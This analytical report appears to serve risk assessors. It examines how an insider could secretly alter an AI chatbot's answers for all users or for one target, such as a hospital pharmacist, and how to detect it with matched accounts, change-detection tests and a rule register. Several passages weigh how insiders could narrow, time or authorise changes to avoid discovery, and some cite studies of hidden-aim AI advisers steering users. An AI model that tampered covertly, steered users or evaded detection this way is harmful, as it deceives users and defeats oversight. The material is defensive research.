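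None of the five is a confirmed case of one employee secretly changing a service against the company's wishes. Apple and Volkswagen admitted what their software did, and Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball, so these were company practices that a number of employees could have revealed. Outside attackers were behind the ASUS case, and X never explained who had ordered its delay. An employee who made a secret change alone would leave fewer colleagues who could tell a reporter about it.

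## What an insider gains and loses by narrowing a change

Narrowing a change usually delays its discovery by users, but it also reduces the number of people affected and can leave clearer evidence inside the company. For example, a rule that one employee added for one hospital might stay hidden for years, but it might also achieve very little. Anyone ranking possible insider changes by risk therefore needs to estimate both what each would accomplish and how soon somebody would discover it.

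### A rough measure of influence

Let n again be the number of exposed users, e the average effect on each of them per month, and t the number of months before somebody discovers the change and the company removes it. Total influence is then roughly

n × e × t

The effect can be anything an assessor can count, such as redirected purchases or faults added to software. Suppose a product has 10 million users and altered answers change one decision a month for every 100 people exposed.

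How long a change goes undiscovered depends on its scope. Companies took between two days and seven weeks to explain most of the known changes that many users noticed, so one month is a reasonable guess for a global change. For a change limited to a country with 1.6 million users, complaints sorted by country would take a little over two months to reach three standard deviations above normal, so the table uses three months.

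Users would take far longer to expose the narrowest changes. If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting a change in a given month, the first report would take an average of 33 months for a topic that concerns 3,000 people, and 42 years for the pharmacist's hospital with its 200 staff. Someone inside the company would probably find the rule first, and workplace fraud gives a rough idea of how long that might take. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. The typical case lasted 12 months before detection. This figure leaves out frauds that nobody detected, so it may be too low.

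| Scope | People exposed | Months before discovery | Decisions changed | How much more each decision must matter to equal the global change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 million | 1 | 100,000 | Baseline |
| One country | 1.6 million | 3 | 48,000 | 2 times |
| One topic | 3,000 | 12 | 360 | 280 times |
| One tenant | 200 | 12 | 24 | 4,200 times |

Secrecy alone can't make up for the smaller audience. The hospital change would have to last more than 4,000 years to change as many decisions as the global change. If users exposed the global change after one day, it would still have changed about 3,300 decisions, 140 times as many as the hospital change would in a year. The inputs are guesses, but a tenfold error in any one of them would still leave the global change ahead. The weakest assumption in this comparison is that every decision matters equally.

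The measure also treats influence as ending at discovery, though it sometimes continues. In the online bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants could keep the book they had chosen or swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. The researchers then told them which books the chatbot had promoted and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

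The same experiment shows that a subtler change isn't always more dangerous. When the chatbot concealed its intent, its effect above chance fell by half, while the share of people who noticed fell by only a third. If the time to discovery is inversely proportional to the share who notice, concealment would reduce total influence by about a quarter. If complaints have to stand out from a steady background, the time is inversely proportional to the square of that share, and concealment would raise total influence by about a sixth. Either way, concealment changes total influence much less than scope does.

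### Covert persuasion of ordinary users

People often imagine a hidden change as slow political persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such persuasion on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

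Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

At the hospital, one percentage point would be two of the 200 staff. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed, but an insider would presumably want to push everyone the same way. If half the staff already agreed with the insider, the change would win over one person in eight weeks. Among 10 million users, it would win over 50,000, which could matter in a close vote. Covert persuasion is therefore a risk mainly when it reaches a whole country or more, and an assessor can treat hidden political persuasion in one ordinary workplace as a very low priority.

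Hidden persuasion may be weak partly because it can't use the methods that make open persuasion strong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and finds that AI systems persuaded better than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from how much information the AI could supply, and how quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A chatbot that must seem neutral can't supply a long series of arguments for one side, and it has to wait for the user to raise the subject.

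A mild slant may have even less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that only gave information, with their usual political lean. Telling a model to argue sharply increased its persuasive effect. The usual lean had no measurable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding.

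An insider may not be able to make up for a small audience by tailoring the arguments to it. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that customised political messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. On that evidence, narrowing a persuasive change would reduce n and leave e about the same.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about open campaigns, but less so about hidden ones, which would be hard to see even if they worked. The eight-week experiment is more direct evidence, but it covered one policy, and many people have settled views on policies before they ask a chatbot anything.

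### When one recipient matters more

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make choices with help from an AI adviser. These were choices on which few people would have a settled view, like picking one of four unfamiliar fitness trackers. One option was designed to be the best and the other three to be worse. When the adviser had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, participants shifted towards a worse one in 61.4% of financial decisions, compared with 28.3% when it was neutral. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who had the adviser with the hidden aim still called it helpful.

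The choices were hypothetical, and the conditions favoured the adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that each conversation lasted at least ten turns and that the advisers had participants' personality profiles. Still, the contrast with political opinion is large, so people seem much easier to steer when they have no view of their own and are about to choose.

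Steering participants took little skill, so an assessor can't assume that only an expert in persuasion could do harm. Participants whose adviser had only a hidden aim shifted towards a worse financial option about as often as those whose adviser also used established tactics of psychological manipulation, who did so in 59.6% of cases. But 28.9% of the second group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of the first.

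Suppose the hospital's chief pharmacist asks the chatbot to compare suppliers before awarding a €6 million contract. If steering changed the outcome one time in three, as it did in the financial scenarios, it would redirect €2 million on average. This is as much as the global change in the table redirects in total, through 100,000 purchases of €20 each. A real contract would probably go through a committee and a formal tender, so one in three is too high. At one in 30, a single altered answer would still redirect €200,000 on average.

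Software can also magnify a narrow change, because one developer's code may run on the computers of millions of people who have never used the chatbot. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe an imagined attack in which a tampered coding model adds subtle flaws only to American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed code. When researchers discover the tampering nine months later, nobody can tell which of the systems updated in that time are safe. The model in this scenario was altered in training, but flawed code would spread the same way if the change were made in the serving layer. For a tenant that writes software, n should include everyone who depends on the code.

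Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias the least worrying kind of hidden tampering, because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. They are more concerned about models that misbehave only under certain conditions, or that pursue an attacker's interests across many situations. They also cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, so some of the most influential recipients are already exposed.

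A tenant's headcount is a poor guide to its risk. An office of ten people that awards large contracts, or maintains software that thousands of companies install, may belong higher on the list than a retailer with 50,000 employees who use the chatbot to write emails.

### Deniability outside and inside the company

People outside the provider can easily dismiss a narrow change as chance or personalisation, and even the provider's own support staff may do so honestly. Chance is a poor explanation for a global change, because many unconnected people make similar complaints, but an insider can still hope that colleagues will mistake a global change for a bug.

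Narrowing a change tends to make it look more suspicious to others inside the company. An engineer who finds an instruction to keep all answers under 100 words could take it for a product decision or a forgotten test. If the instruction applies only to one hospital, the engineer has reason to ask who chose that hospital and why.

Suppose an investigator roughly estimates that 1 in 100 unexplained changes is malicious, and that half of the malicious ones name a single customer, compared with 1 in 100 of the innocent ones. Such names are then 50 times as common among malicious changes as among innocent ones, so finding one raises the probability of malice from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3. Few companies would ignore a probability that high, even though it is well short of proof.

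A specific condition can reveal that a change was deliberate, as a case from ordinary software shows. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* (2025), the developer Davis Lu added code to an employer's systems that would lock out all users if the company disabled Lu's account. The code took effect in September 2019, when the company put Lu on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. Lu had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of accounts. The lockout applied to everyone, but its condition depended on one person and would have been hard to mistake for a fault. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

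Few insiders would put their own initials in a rule. But a rule that singles out a customer may still reveal who gains from it, such as a competing supplier, and that may lead to an employee connected to the supplier.

The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes a related argument about models with a hidden loyalty to a person. A model might pick up a mild preference for its creators by accident in training, so discovering one would probably lead to an investigation of the model but not of any employee. An employee would be less likely to convince anyone that a loyalty had leaked from a research project if it looked designed to escape notice. A training accident is an even weaker excuse for a serving-layer rule that names a customer, because training doesn't produce such rules.

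The advantage for investigators shrinks if the company has many legitimate rules for individual customers. A provider with 5,000 special contracts may have thousands of conditions that name a customer, so one more would not look strange. It would become suspicious only if someone compared it with the contract and found that the customer had never asked for it.

### The costs of precision

An insider who wants to affect one customer must be able to recognise that customer's requests. An employee who can edit a system prompt may not know which account made a request, and an employee who manages customer contracts may not be able to change the prompt. Narrowing a change can therefore require a colleague's help or more access than a global change would.

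Each extra person might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated this risk from three exposed scandals. In Grimes's model, if each of N people has a probability q of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that it comes out within t years is

1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)^N))

With the highest of the three estimates of q, about 1 in 4,000, one person would have a 0.02% chance of exposing the secret in a year, and five people a 0.12% chance. Grimes later corrected the formula for groups whose size varies, but not the one for groups of constant size like these.

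Those estimates are probably too low for a small group. Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret, which lowers the estimate for each person. The highest figure comes from a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, for which Grimes counted 500 laboratory staff, although only 28 agents were directly involved in the disputed hair analysis. With 28 people instead of 500, the same calculation gives each person about a 1 in 230 chance of exposing the secret each year, and five people together about a 2% chance, so the secret would still be fairly safe from the people who took part in it.

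Bystanders may be a greater threat. Tips exposed 43% of the fraud cases that ACFE studied, and 55% of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about a quarter of the cases. Someone who is asked to look up a customer's account number, without knowing why, may remember the request when the customer complains.

Accomplices can also make a scheme more effective by helping one another get past controls. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together. These figures cover only detected cases, and larger schemes may need more people. Even so, the need for a second person does not guarantee safety.

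Targeting errors can also make a change more likely to be reported publicly. Suppose a rule meant to identify the hospital's staff from their questions correctly picks out 190 of the 200, but also wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the product's other users. It would then alter answers for about 10,000 people who have nothing to do with the hospital, and they would make up about 98% of the people exposed. The expected number of public reports would rise from 0.002 to 0.1 a month, and the average wait for the first one would fall from 42 years to about ten months.

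A rule based on the hospital's account would avoid most of these errors, but it would contain the hospital's identity, which is the hardest evidence to explain inside the company. Making a rule more precise therefore lowers the risk that users will notice the change, but raises the risk that colleagues will and makes it harder to deny.

Even an exact rule can miss its target. The pharmacist may use a private account at home, and the hospital may move its staff to a new contract or a different product. An insider's narrow rule might then go unused for months, as most of Uber's Greyball tags in Portland did for two weeks. During that time the rule would achieve nothing and still add to the risk of discovery.

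### When a global change serves an insider better

Narrowing a change makes most sense for an insider who needs a long time and has a valuable target. An insider who wants to influence a vote tomorrow may need neither, because a global change would only have to last a day. xAI explained Grok's "white genocide" replies in less than two days, which was quick by industry standards but could still have been too slow for an event that same evening.

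Research on persuasion gives some support to the idea that late changes matter more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a persuasive conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. An early change would therefore lose more than half its effect by the day of the vote and give users more time to notice it.

But a short change has less time to work. If the effect of the covert argument in the eight-week experiment built up evenly, two days of it would win over about 1,800 out of 10 million people, assuming that half began on the other side. Open persuasion works faster. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which about six minutes of conversation with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. However, a chatbot that suddenly campaigned for a candidate would cause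 an immediate outcry, and many users would refuse to discuss the subject. A last-minute change is a real danger, but the evidence doesn't show that it could easily swing a vote.

Other deadlines may be easier to exploit, because people who ask when a tender closes need no persuading and may act on the answer. But they can also check it against the official notice, so someone would probably spot the mistake quickly. For any dated event, an assessor should compare how long discovery is likely to take with the time left before the event. A mistake that goes unnoticed for three days may be harmless in an ordinary month but decisive in the last week of a tender.

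A senior manager with the authority to change a product for everyone can do so openly and conceal only the reason. Colleagues would see an approved policy, and any investigator would find a proper record of the approval. To show that the manager had abused the position, the investigator would have to prove a motive, which is much harder than finding an unauthorised edit. A broad setting makes the motive harder to prove because it doesn't name anyone.

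The fraud data suggest that a ranking based only on what a junior engineer could do in secret would leave out some of the most damaging cases. Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds that ACFE studied, but their median loss was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Executives have access to more money than other staff, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of authority alone. More than half of the frauds occurred because controls were missing or somebody had overridden them.

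Forethought warns that once AI companies have the tools and skills to alter answers under hidden conditions, governments could pressure them to use those tools for other purposes, as they have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Staff who carried out such a request would be following instructions, so a search for rogue employees would miss them.

An insider who makes a change with open authority also takes a risk, because more colleagues see the change and any of them may object or tell others about it. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was official policy, but Anthropic disclosed the plan in its system card, and the secrecy lasted only about two days.

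## Testing from outside with many accounts

Ordinary users rarely find a narrow change, because each sees few altered answers and has little to compare them with. A tester can collect altered and unaltered answers by asking a service the same questions from many accounts. The tester doesn't need access to the company's systems, but does need accounts that meet the condition for the change and enough answers to rule out chance differences.

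### Running a comparison

Suppose a health regulator suspects that a chatbot favours one insulin supplier when people in Portugal ask for a recommendation. Before collecting any answers, the regulator should write down the condition it is testing and the result it expects, which is that accounts in Portugal will get this supplier's name first more often than accounts in Spain. It then can't pick out whichever difference happens to appear. The condition should also be precise, because if only half the accounts in the Portuguese group meet it, the difference between the groups halves and the regulator needs about four times as many answers to detect it.

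The next step is to build matched accounts, which differ only in the feature under test. Here they would share a language, subscription and preferences but differ in country. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* describes a setup that could be adapted for this, although its researchers were comparing apps with APIs. They opened five accounts on ChatGPT and three each on Claude and Gemini, and gave each company's accounts the same plan and visible settings. They turned off memory and chat history, sent everything from one network, and started a new browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question.

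The regulator then sends identical questions from both groups at the same time, so that an update released between two batches isn't mistaken for a difference between countries. The same researchers wrote software that waited until every session had the question ready, then submitted them all within seconds of each other. It helps to ask for something easy to classify, such as the name of one supplier. Some questions should also cover unrelated subjects, on which the regulator expects no difference.

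Whoever scores the answers should not know which account produced them. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested this kind of blinding on an AI judge that graded whether a chatbot had acted on what it remembered about a user. The judge normally knew which of two responses had drawn on that memory. For 200 samples, the researchers removed the labels and shuffled the two responses. The judge reached the same verdict on 95% of them, and the ten disagreements split evenly. Blinding made little difference there, but it takes very little effort, and a human scorer who hopes to expose a scandal may be less neutral than the AI judge.

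A regulator that tests several suppliers, countries and topics must also correct for the number of comparisons. In the API study, researchers asked each of three ChatGPT accounts 200 questions three times, and the accounts answered 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% correctly. A gap as large as the one between the first two would arise by chance between identical accounts about one time in 25, which many testers would call significant. But there were three possible pairs, and a test of all three accounts together found no reliable difference, so a tester who picked out that one pair after seeing the results would have raised a false alarm. Accounts on Claude and Gemini hardly differed.

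Finally, the regulator should repeat the test with fresh accounts. A difference that arose by chance seldom appears twice, and one that arose because an account was routed to a faulty server will usually disappear. Fresh accounts don't help when the suspected change targets a single account, because they wouldn't receive it. In that case the regulator has to repeat the questions from the same account on other days and replace only the comparison accounts.

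### How many accounts, and how many answers

If a change affects a share f of accounts, the chance that n randomly chosen accounts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. This reaches 95% when n is about

3/f

If f is 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 accounts. The three accounts in the check above would have had a 0.3% chance of including an affected one. For the pharmacist's hospital, with 200 staff among 10 million users, the tester would need about 150,000. Even that estimate is too low, because it assumes the tester can sample existing accounts at random. The tester has to open new accounts, and none of them would fall under the hospital's contract.

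An affected account in the sample is useful only if the tester collects enough answers to recognise it. Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when the difference exists. To compare two groups in which a supplier comes first with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is about

[z₁√(2m(1 − m)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

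where m is the average of p₁ and p₂. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the tester will accept, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, and is 0.84 for 80%. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives about 390 answers per group.

With 1,000 comparisons and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 50 would look significant even if nobody had changed anything. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This raises z₁ to 4.06 and the number of answers needed per group to about 1,190.

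| Change in how often the supplier comes first | Comparisons | Answers per group | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 390 | 780 |
| 50% to 55% | 1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 660 | 13,200 |
| 50% to 60% | 1,000 | 1,190 | 2.4 million |

The correction only triples the size of each group. Most of the extra work in a broad search comes from running 1,000 tests. Testing one specific suspicion takes 780 answers, compared with 2.4 million when the tester has none. Even a list of ten plausible suspicions cuts the larger number by a factor of about 180. A complaint from a pharmacist, or knowledge of which supplier stands to gain, can therefore save more work than any improvement in the statistics. Similarly, none of the fixed-prompt techniques in Lamerton and Roger's audits found the hidden loyalty until the auditors knew the politician's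 name.

A tester without such a lead can search in two stages. In the first, the tester runs all 1,000 comparisons with 390 answers per group and no correction, which flags about 50 false alarms along with any real change it detects. In the second, the tester retests only the flagged comparisons, using fresh accounts and a correction for about 50 comparisons. This reduces the total to roughly 870,000 answers, but the search will detect a real change only 64% of the time, because the change has to pass two tests with 80% power each.

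All these figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers from one account may resemble each other, as they did when Anthropic's faulty routing was "sticky". If a tester collects 39 answers from each of ten accounts, and the correlation between answers from the same account is 0.05, the 390 answers carry as much information as about 135 independent ones. For the same total number of answers, it is therefore better to use more accounts and ask fewer questions from each.

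There is also a practical limit to how fast each account can send questions. The API study sent at most 150 every three hours, to avoid burdening the providers and triggering their defences against automated use. At that pace, collecting 390 answers from one account would take about eight hours, and the search for 2.4 million answers would take 1,000 accounts two days.

### Telling a changed model from chance

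Comparing two groups works when the tester knows what to ask about. Other tests check whether a model still behaves as it did before, or behaves like its maker's version, without assuming what might have changed.

Checking for identical answers doesn't work, even with openly available models. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, setting every system to choose the most likely token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. The researchers also tried a statistical test that compares two sets of answers. When only one answer in five came from a quantised copy, the test flagged a difference about as often as it would have by chance.

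A more sensitive approach uses the model's token probabilities, which some APIs return on request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of each reply. These numbers fluctuate, so the test averages them for each token over two periods and measures the gap between the averages. It then shuffles the replies between the periods many times. If random shuffles seldom produce a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

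The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves a particular model, for more than four months. They had no way to know when a change had happened, so they used a very strict threshold to limit false alarms. A signal counted only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of the providers they asked about early findings, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. Detected changes are thus ordinary, and one alone is weak evidence of tampering. The method also works only on endpoints that return the probabilities, and only 23% of those that responded on a large marketplace did.

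*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences make the model return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A very small change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing, whereas it wouldn't displace a token that was clearly the most likely. The paper proves that, as temperature falls towards zero, a slight change becomes extremely easy to detect when two tokens are tied and almost impossible to detect when one is clearly the most likely.

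B3IT finds such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five prompts as a baseline. Every later check sends each of the five prompts three times. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, all three responses will match one time in four, so checking a single prompt would give frequent false alarms. All five prompts would each get three matching responses by chance in only about one check in 1,000.

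The researchers searched for tied prompts on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days. To filter out brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the old and new patterns each lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints showed such a change. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one model to an entirely different one. Nobody confirmed the other seven, so the rate of false alarms in the field is unknown.

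In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. B3IT did so 90% of the time and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier method that used only the text of answers reached 88% and cost $67, about 30 times as much. B3IT requires access to the first token the model writes, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, where the first visible word came after that reasoning.

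Both methods suit a change that affects every request. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model for one request in ten is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. The tester runs a private copy of the model that the provider claims to serve, and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different temperatures, settings and default instructions, which make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The provider fails if this count is higher than almost any that the tester's own copy produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was between five and eight answers in 200, depending on the model and type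 of request.

The researchers tried the test on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models. It wrongly flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups and cost less than 16 cents in API charges. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. When that version gave long answers at default settings, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers.

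The test sometimes raised an alarm because the text differed, even though the model had not changed. Mei and colleagues found that one endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A hospital chatbot with added instructions would probably fail too, unless the tester gave the private copy the same instructions. API-TAIL needs that copy, so nobody outside the companies can use it on models whose weights are not public, such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

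The number of questions needed to catch a partial change depends on whether single altered answers stand out. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test called IRIS that requests random numbers from a service, because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. IRIS uses a small trial run to work out how many questions an audit will need. When enough of the substitute model's answers are recognisable, that number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of altered traffic, so a share ten times smaller needs about ten times as many questions. If the change shows up only as a shift in an average, the same reduction in share means about 100 times as many questions.

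### What these tests cannot see

Each of these methods tests only what the provider serves to the tester's own account, so even hourly B3IT checks from a private account would miss a change limited to the pharmacist's hospital. Even if a rule limited to insulin applied to the tester's account, B3IT and probability tracking would miss it when they use prompts as meaningless as "x". API-TAIL uses ordinary questions, but some would have to be about insulin to detect the rule.

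The hospital could run the tests itself. If it reaches the model through an API under its own contract, B3IT would cost a few dollars a year. Running the test from a public account as well would help it tell a change limited to the hospital from an ordinary update, which should show up in both accounts within a short time. Staff who use a chat app usually can't set the temperature or see token probabilities, so they would have to compare ordinary answers.

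### Comparing a tenant with a public account or another cloud

A tenant that tests its own service doesn't need to search for an affected account. If the hospital has a single suspicion about one kind of question, it needs only the 780 answers in the table, half from its own service and half from a public account. It should use invented cases so that no patient's details are sent outside the hospital.

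A difference between the two services may have a harmless cause, such as the access route. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* found that, across nine sets of test questions and seven systems, models scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the corresponding chat app. The largest gap on a test of ability was 19 points. Adding system prompts that people had circulated as the apps' own hardly reduced the average gap. A hospital that uses a chat app should therefore compare it with the public app rather than the API, after copying its own instructions and documents into the public account.

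Another company's cloud is an attractive baseline because an insider who can change one service may have no access to the other. But the two clouds may run the same model on different chips and at different precision. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers that offered the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of the 15 pairs, and they traced this to such technical differences. A sensitive test will therefore nearly always find a difference between two clouds, even if no one has tampered with either.

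The hospital can allow for this by measuring the gap on other subjects too. Suppose its chatbot and the public one disagree by three points on questions about wound care, blood pressure and staff rotas, but by 13 points on insulin suppliers. A difference in chips or general settings would be unlikely to widen the gap only on insulin. Because both gaps vary by chance, detecting an extra ten points takes about 780 answers in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in total. Software could collect these in a few days from a handful of accounts.

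### Simulated users and donated answers

Some conditions depend on who the user seems to be, and a blank test account may not meet them. AI agents can now simulate users for weeks. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 simulated users on the social network X for 24 days around the American election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas with different backgrounds and political views and gave each one 80 accounts. A language model read every post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

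Within each persona, 20 accounts served as a baseline and the rest differed from them in one signal that X could see or infer: age, gender or location. Because the same persona controlled all 80 accounts, a consistent difference between groups had to come from X's response to that signal. The agents only had to be realistic enough for X to personalise their feeds, since any oddity in their behaviour was the same in every group.

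Averaged over all personas, the signals seemed to have almost no effect. Two of 18 effects passed the usual 5% threshold, and neither survived the correction for multiple comparisons. But 26 of the 252 effects on particular personas passed the 5% threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce, and joint tests confirmed that the signals mattered for some users. The same signal pushed content up for one persona and down for another, so the effects cancelled out in the average. An auditor who pools all users could miss a targeted change for the same reason. Splitting the data can reveal such a change, but it requires a correction for the additional tests. With only 20 accounts in each group, Morosini and colleagues treated the results for single personas as exploratory.

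The experiment studied a news feed, but its design would also work for a chatbot. An agent could spend weeks asking the questions a hospital pharmacist would ask, while a matched agent asked the same questions from an account with a different stated profession. Comparing the answers could reveal a change that depends on what a service infers about its users, but not one that depends on the hospital's contract, because no agent can join the hospital's staff.

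Real users can donate their saved memories and personal instructions along with their answers, as participants did in the study by Wang and colleagues. A hospital could organise the same thing among its staff. If each person contributed ten answers, and answers from one person were slightly correlated as in the earlier example, the hospital would need about 57 of its 200 staff to match 390 independent answers. It would also need an equal number of people from outside the hospital for comparison.

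Donated answers come from accounts with real histories, but the tester has little control over how they are collected. People skip questions, paste the wrong reply or drop out, and those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Recruiting them also takes money and time, so donation suits an occasional check better than daily monitoring. Simulated users are easier to control and to run every day, but they lack real histories. An auditor could use simulated users to search for a suspicious pattern, then ask a smaller number of real users whether it appears in their accounts.

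### Innocent differences that look like targeting

Personalisation is the most common source of false leads, and two accounts that start out identical can diverge. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT saves far more memories on its own than at the user's request. Two accounts that send the same messages may therefore end up with different memories, so a tester should read the saved memories before each round. Volunteers can help separate the causes by asking every question twice, once with memory on and once with it off. A difference caused by personal history should shrink when memory is off, while a rule that names the account would still apply.

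Staged releases are harder to rule out, because a company may be testing a new version on some of its users without saying so. Suppose half of all accounts, chosen at random, are in such a trial. If a tester has two accounts in Portugal and two in Spain, there is a one in eight chance that both accounts in one country will get the new version and neither in the other will, which would look like a rule about countries. With ten accounts in each country, the chance of such a split falls to about one in 500,000. Repeating the test with new accounts also helps, because the company will assign them separately. Neither method works if the company is releasing the new version country by country. In that case, the tester can only check for an announcement and repeat the test some weeks later.

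Test accounts may also get different treatment because they are new. OpenAI's age prediction relies partly on how long an account has existed, so a batch of new accounts could receive the safeguards meant for teenagers. The accounts on X were also all new, and Morosini and colleagues warn that the platform may treat established users' profiles differently. Giving each account a history is a partial remedy. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of what chatbots do with dead people's data, the researchers told each chatbot an invented name, age, country and set of hobbies a day before questioning it. These details are still a poor substitute for the history of an account used for a year of hospital work. A company can also single out testers on purpose, as Uber did with Portland's officials, so a clean result from known test accounts is weaker evidence than the same result from ordinary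 ones.

Terms of service can stop a test before it produces results, because many providers restrict automated use of their apps and some limit how many accounts a person may hold. The researchers who studied X consulted a law clinic and relied on an American court decision in favour of researchers who break such terms, but a tester in another country may not have that protection. Suspensions can also bias the results. If a provider closes more of the Portuguese accounts than the Spanish ones, the remaining groups may no longer match, so a tester should report how many accounts each group lost.

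A tenant is in a stronger position than an outside researcher because it can negotiate. The hospital could ask for a contract that lets it send automated test questions, keep the answers and compare them with those from a public account. This would let it lawfully test its own account, which outsiders can't reach.

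## Checking from inside the company and limiting who can be singled out

An outside tester who doesn't know what to look for may need millions of answers to find a change that affects one group. The provider's staff can find the same change without asking the question that triggers it, because the change is a condition in the software.

A narrow change is hard for users to notice, but it stands out in the company's records if the provider logs which rules applied to each request. An analyst can sort the rules by how many customers each has affected, fewest first, and a rule that has only ever affected the pharmacist's hospital will be near the top. If 5,000 rules each concern a single customer, and comparing one with the customer's contract takes five minutes, one person could check them all in about ten weeks. A random sample of 100 would not be enough, because it would include a single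 bad rule only 2% of the time.

Banerjee and Aarne describe four defences against tampering with AI systems: securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring the model in use as if someone might have compromised it. They consider poisoned training data the main threat and give other routes lower priority because they are easier to detect. For example, developers can detect crude damage to a model's weights by comparing the model with saved copies and their test scores. They would not find a serving-layer rule this way, because it leaves the weights intact. The company can easily detect such a rule only if it knows which rules should be there.

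### A register of rules

A register lists every rule that depends on who is asking, where they are or what they are asking about. The hospital's entry might give its account number, the instructions added to its chatbot, the contract clause that allows them, the employee responsible and an expiry date. The classifiers behind safety filters belong in the register too, because they depend on the topic of a request.

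Staff then compare the register with the running software, which doesn't require them to judge whether an answer about insulin, for example, is slightly biased. Someone has to explain any rule in the software that isn't in the register, and a registered rule that is missing from the software may be a safeguard that someone removed.

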